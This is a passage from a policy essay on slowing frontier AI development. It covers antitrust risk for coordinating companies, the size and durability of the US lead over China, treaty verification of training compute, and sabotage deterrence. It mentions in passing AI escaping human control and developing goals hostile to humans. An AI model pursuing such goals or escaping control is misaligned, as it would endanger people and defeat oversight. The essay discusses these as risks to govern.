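No ruling had been reported by early December. The plaintiffs may struggle to prove that the companies agreed on speed. Competitors may lawfully make similar choices for their own reasons, and praising an essay doesn't commit a company to building AI more slowly. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Altman's most definite promise that day was to match Anthropic in giving outside evaluators employee-like access, which doesn't limit speed. Lehane's remark may help the plaintiffs more because it shows private contact between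 the companies. But they must also show that subscribers were harmed, which may be difficult because OpenAI kept releasing new models that autumn.

The companies' obvious defense is that nobody promised to slow down. That may well be true, but companies that hear their rivals say so in court have less reason to expect restraint from them. The suit also makes conditional commitments riskier. A company that slows down alone is safe from antitrust law but may lose customers. It can protect its business by saying publicly that it will slow down if its rivals do, but plaintiffs could present that statement as an offer to those rivals.

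### Is existing law enough?

Evan Miller, a lawyer at V&E, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust waiver suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection and oversight. Most of the experts who answered the U.S. Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another expected Congress to write an exemption badly. The most common view was that companies need only guidance from the antitrust agencies.

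The opposing argument is that companies avoid even lawful cooperation if a mistake could be ruinous. Suppose a joint safety project is worth $20 million to a company, and its lawyers see a 5% chance of a $500 million judgment. The expected loss is $25 million, so the company stays out, even though its lawyers think the project is almost certainly legal. If courts also accept a request for a waiver as evidence of guilt, companies will hesitate to ask for one.

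Liability can undo an agreement in the same way. In the assurance game described earlier, the belief threshold was one half. If expected legal costs reduce each developer's payoff from mutual restraint from 3 to 2.5, the threshold rises to two thirds. If they reduce it to 2, a developer has no reason to hold back even if it is certain that others will.

Each side is right about a different kind of agreement. Existing law probably has room for shared research and fair tests, and guidance could reassure companies that are too nervous to work together on them. An agreement to cap speed would be harder to defend. One of the Chamber's experts, who favored guidance, doubted that the Professional Engineers decision lets courts weigh safety benefits against a loss of competition at all, and guidance can't change that decision.

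### Would an exemption protect the leaders?

Officials have been suspicious of the companies' motives. The Trump administration called the request for an exemption "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that ask for both safety regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption, Huamani reports. Outside government, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime.

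In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of using a joint pollution-control program to avoid competing over the equipment, thereby delaying its introduction. The carmakers settled the case. If AI developers were allowed to discuss their pace, they could likewise agree to postpone an expensive safeguard, or move from discussing release dates to discussing prices.

A speed cap alone would do little to protect its members from new competitors, because it would not slow outsiders down. It would mainly protect members from each other, since each could delay spending on its next model without falling behind the rest. To stop members from adding terms that shut newcomers out, Congress could limit an antitrust exemption to agreements on the pace of training and release, exclude agreements on prices or customers, and make the exemption expire after a few years.

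An innocent answer to Ferguson's suspicion is that a company that wants regulation might also want an exemption to cover the years before Congress passes any. That answer is more convincing if the exemption ends when the regulation begins.

### Guidance, an exemption or a law for everyone

| Route | Stops private lawsuits? | Binds developers that refuse to join? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance from the antitrust agencies | No | No |
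| Exemption passed by Congress | Yes, if it covers them | No |
| Government rule on speed | Yes, for companies that only obey it | Yes, within the country |

Guidance is the quickest option. A company can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission gives similar advisory opinions. Neither prevents customers from suing, so a letter would not have blocked Buist v. Anthropic. Trump's signature on the White House Accord does not by itself protect the companies that signed it either, because the Supreme Court held in 1940 that officials' tacit approval of oil companies' scheme to prop up prices did not give the companies immunity.

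Only Congress can create a full exemption from federal antitrust law, and it would have to override state antitrust laws as well. In 2026, months before the September dispute, senators secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defense bill, according to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026). Congress had not enacted any exemption when the consumers sued. An exemption also would not change the participation threshold, because it would only permit an agreement, and a developer could still refuse to sign and take the members' customers.

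A law that limits every frontier developer's speed deals with both problems. Companies that obey it have not made an agreement with each other, and none of them can opt out. They can also lobby for it together, because the Supreme Court has protected joint lobbying from antitrust claims since 1961, even when the aim is to reduce competition. Amodei's second essay asks for this kind of law. Such a law is the hardest option to achieve, because Congress would have to agree on the limit itself and Trump has rejected calls for regulation.

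### The European Union

An American exemption would not cover Europe, where the developers sell the same models. EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, except those that improve products or promote technical progress, as long as consumers get a fair share of the benefit, the restrictions are necessary and some competition remains. A pact to slow technical progress would be hard to fit within that exception, though its members could argue that it improves products by making AI safer.

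In the EU, the companies would have to judge for themselves whether their agreement was legal. The EU abolished individual exemptions in 2004, as Constantin points out, and its only informal safe harbor for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability. When Amodei asked the US government for a waiver, nobody had asked the EU for anything similar. The European Commission can offer informal guidance on new questions, but that guidance does not bind courts. If the companies judged wrongly, the Commission could fine each of them up to 10% of its worldwide annual revenue, or $8 billion for a company with revenue of $80 billion.

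## Must Chinese developers join, and could anyone check that they had?

An American law limiting the speed of AI development would bind every frontier developer in the United States but none in China. Amodei accepted in his September essay that this limits how far a slowdown can go. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies' lead over authoritarian countries, above all China (quoted in Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). If American companies slowed by more than that, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead.

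### How long does a lead last?

Suppose that American developers are L months ahead, measured in progress at their full speed. If they slow to a fraction f of that speed while Chinese developers advance at v times it, the lead lasts

L / (v − f) months.

With a lead of seven months and China at full speed (v = 1), an American pause uses up the lead in seven months. If American developers instead slow to half speed, the lead lasts 14 months, and at three-quarter speed it lasts 28. In all three cases, they end up seven months behind where they would have been, so the lead allows seven months of extra safety work, less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for.

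The result changes if China moves faster or slower than that. Each cell in this table gives the number of months the lead lasts, followed by the delay it buys:

| American speed | China at 75% | China at 100% | China at 125% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paused | 9.3, buys 9.3 | 7, buys 7 | 5.6, buys 5.6 |
| 50% | 28, buys 14 | 14, buys 7 | 9.3, buys 4.7 |
| 75% | Never runs out | 28, buys 7 | 14, buys 3.5 |

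If chip controls held China to 75% speed, American developers could slow to that speed indefinitely without losing their lead. If China moved at 125%, the lead would run out in 28 months even if American developers didn't slow down. In that case, they would gain more time by pausing at once than by slowing gently.

Copying can make it either more or less necessary for Chinese developers to join. They can speed up through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of this, but that analysts see other reasons for their progress. However, Chinese developers can't copy models that don't exist yet, so an American slowdown would also slow any progress that depends on copying. If half of China's progress came from copying, an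 American slowdown to 50% of normal speed would slow China to 75%, and the American lead would last 14 months instead of seven.

A spy who stole a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), however, could wipe out most of the lead in a day. An American company that published its best model's weights would also give its lead away. If Americans ever fall behind, Chinese companies that publish their weights make it easier for them to catch up.

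### How large is the lead?

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14, according to Epoch AI. In April 2026, the American government's testing center, CAISI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. DeepSeek said in its own paper that the gap was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

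According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, and it beat the best American models at front-end coding. The blogger scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the gap with American models depended on the test. Kimi K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on an index weighted towards agents and short coding problems, but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch AI's broader index.

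Kimi K3's weakness in cyberattacks was clearer. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model never ran code of its choice on the target in 41 attempts, while the strongest American models succeeded in 20 on average. The newest estimate, from late November, is that Chinese models may fall up to nine months behind (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

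Most of these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Amodei's argument depends instead on how long Chinese developers will take to reach the current American level. Based on the trends in July, scaling01 expected them to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview 8.6 to 11 months after its April 2026 launch, give or take several months. American companies also have stronger models that they haven't released. Seven months is therefore a reasonable working figure, though it may be low.

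### Can the United States afford to slow down alone?

Berkowitz reports that David Sacks, a former Trump official, was among those who replied to Amodei that slowing down just lets adversaries without such qualms catch up. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson said the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. This argument works well against a long pause but less well against a small slowdown. If the US slowed to 90% of its full speed and China moved at that full speed, a seven-month American lead would last almost six years.

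In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) of the research group Forethought argues that a lead of a few months matters less than computing power, and that the United States has about nine times as much of it as China. Parrack proposes capping the computing power that companies use for research while letting them keep deploying AI. A leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. If so, the American company could slow its research to 53% of full speed and still match the Chinese company's pace.

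If American research were already that much faster, the gap would be growing by almost six months a year. Epoch AI's figures show no such steady growth, perhaps because following is easier than leading. Parrack expects computing power to matter more as AI does more of the research, so the estimate may fit the coming years better than past ones.

China might also pool its computing power in one project. If five American companies equally split nine times China's computing power, each would have only 1.8 times as much as the Chinese project. By the same scaling, each would be about 1.35 times as fast as the Chinese project, so it could slow only to 74% of its full speed without becoming slower than that project.

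Parrack also argues that a slowdown may matter less than it seems, because failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months. A slowdown would also give companies time to protect their models from spies, and the lead is unreliable without that protection. Parrack adds that if Chinese models did draw level, the United States could still run about nine times as many copies of its own. That would be a great advantage in an economy or a war in which both sides used similar AI. It would help much less if a slightly better model could improve itself quickly and leave the others behind.

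### What have China's government and developers said?

In his essay, Amodei also asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China. China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to Stan (2026) in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei is trying to widen the American lead while admitting that pacing will eventually require China's cooperation. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models.

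Beijing dislikes the plan, but Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the same risks, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). On September 26, the two governments agreed to set up a formal dialogue on AI, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). That month, the White House also announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's escaped AI agent for an attack, but it wouldn't limit what either side builds.

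On November 16, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the possibility of an intelligence explosion, warning that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy.

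Three days later, Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and said afterward that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed to keep people involved in military decisions. The Chinese government's brief account of the meeting adds little.

Chan, a China specialist who testified to Congress in April, said that Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy, in factories, hospitals and schools, and are not aiming for AGI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. Chinese companies may have different aims from their government. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls AI that improves itself "a very plain idea". A government that doesn't share those ambitions might find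 it easier to limit them, but it might change its mind if it came to believe that the Americans were about to gain a decisive advantage.

### What could persuade China to sign?

Amodei wants coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". Under that plan, China would accept inspections, stay behind and get no chips in return. The controls allow a longer unilateral slowdown but make a joint one harder to negotiate. The United States could offer to relax them in exchange for verified limits, but it could not take back chips already sold if the deal failed.

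American negotiators would probably want a limit on the speed of progress, and Chinese negotiators a ceiling on capability. If both countries slowed to half speed, China would take 14 months to cover a seven-month lead, so a speed limit favors the leader. Under a ceiling, China could keep advancing until it caught up. A compromise might set a ceiling above the current American level, with speed limits on both countries until they reach it.

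Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, want a treaty first. Their 2025 draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10^24 calculations. Inspectors would monitor runs above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a monitored facility. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, took 4 × 10^24 calculations to train, so the treaty would ban training runs well below the current frontier.

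Such a treaty would not require the United States to give up any of its lead before China had promised anything. But it would not slow development during negotiations either, and Amodei considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

### How could each side check?

Training a large model takes many chips, a building to put them in and a lot of electricity. Inspectors can look for each of these:

| Method | What it can show | What it would miss |
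|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a country has | Smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and what the chips are doing |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether declared chips are there and, with access to records, what they run | Secret sites, and training disguised as serving customers |
| Measuring power use and heat | Large undeclared sites | Small sites, sites hidden inside other industries, and what the power is for |
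| Limiting the size of training runs | Whether a declared run breaks a clear rule | Better training methods, and work split into runs below the limit |

How well these methods work depends on the limit. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second and might average 40% of that in training. At that rate, a run of 10^26 calculations would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days and draw around 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run of 10^24 would need only 290 chips and 0.4 megawatts for the same period, so it could fit in an ordinary commercial building. A strict limit is therefore much harder to check from outside than a loose one, and checking it depends on knowing where the chips are. This is why the draft treaty covers such small groups of chips. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24.

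A small error in counting chips can hide a large violation. If a country has a million H100s and inspectors miss 5% of them, the uncounted 50,000 could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about two months. The limit also weakens as training methods improve. If better methods halve the computing power needed for a given capability every year, after three years a run at the limit could achieve what once took eight times as much. The draft treaty therefore restricts some research, but a few researchers testing ideas on small models would be far harder to find than a data center.

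Chips could also report or restrict their own use, as *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes. Both countries would have to trust that nobody had tampered with the chips, and older ones would lack the feature.

As with companies, inspectors have to find a serious violation before the cheat can benefit from it. Suppose both countries have paused with the United States seven months ahead. If China secretly resumed at full speed and inspectors found out within three months, the United States would have four months to respond. If the two countries were level, the cheat would be ahead from the first day. A country that uses up its whole lead by slowing down unilaterally therefore has no margin left when it negotiates a treaty. Gan found that the margin in a two-country pause also shrinks as both sides accumulate chips.

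An inspector who can confirm what a data center is training may also learn how to copy the model or where to attack the building. Each government would therefore want inspectors to check narrow questions, such as whether a training run exceeded the limit, without learning anything else.

### Whose consent is necessary?

An agreement might not need every country with a data center to join, because a few companies dominate the supply of advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. If the governments that host these companies and their main suppliers agreed to allow sales only to buyers that accept inspection, few other countries could reach the frontier. A handful of governments could then count toward the participation threshold in place of a much larger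 number of potential developers.

China is the main exception because it already has skilled developers and many chips, and it makes some chips of its own, though not many. The Decoder reports that Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce only 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping export controls, but if the figures are roughly right, outsiders could limit how fast China's computing power grows even without its consent. They could also inspect the foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent chips, but they couldn't check what China does with the chips it already has at home. A pact meant to outlast the American lead therefore needs the Chinese government's signature. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu wouldn't need to sign separately, provided that the government can make them comply.

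### Could the threat of sabotage replace an agreement?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed an alternative in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that doesn't require any state to sign an agreement. A state that saw a rival approaching a dangerous lead would sabotage the rival's project. It might begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go on to bomb data centers. If every state expected this response, none would gain by racing for dominance. Hendrycks and his coauthors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argue that the great powers are already in this situation. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centers away from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

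The main objection is that nobody would know when to strike. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually and largely out of sight. A state that attacks too early may start a war over an ordinary training run, and one that waits may find the rival has already copied its model to other sites. If spies need three months to recognize a runaway project and the project needs only two to get beyond reach, the threat won't deter anyone who knows this. Fear of striking too late could also make governments "quick on the trigger in a crisis", as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns of first strikes in general.

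Deterrence therefore depends on much the same knowledge as a treaty does, but spies would have to gather it without inspectors' access. Under a treaty, a government that suspected cheating could ask to see the data center before deciding whether to attack it.
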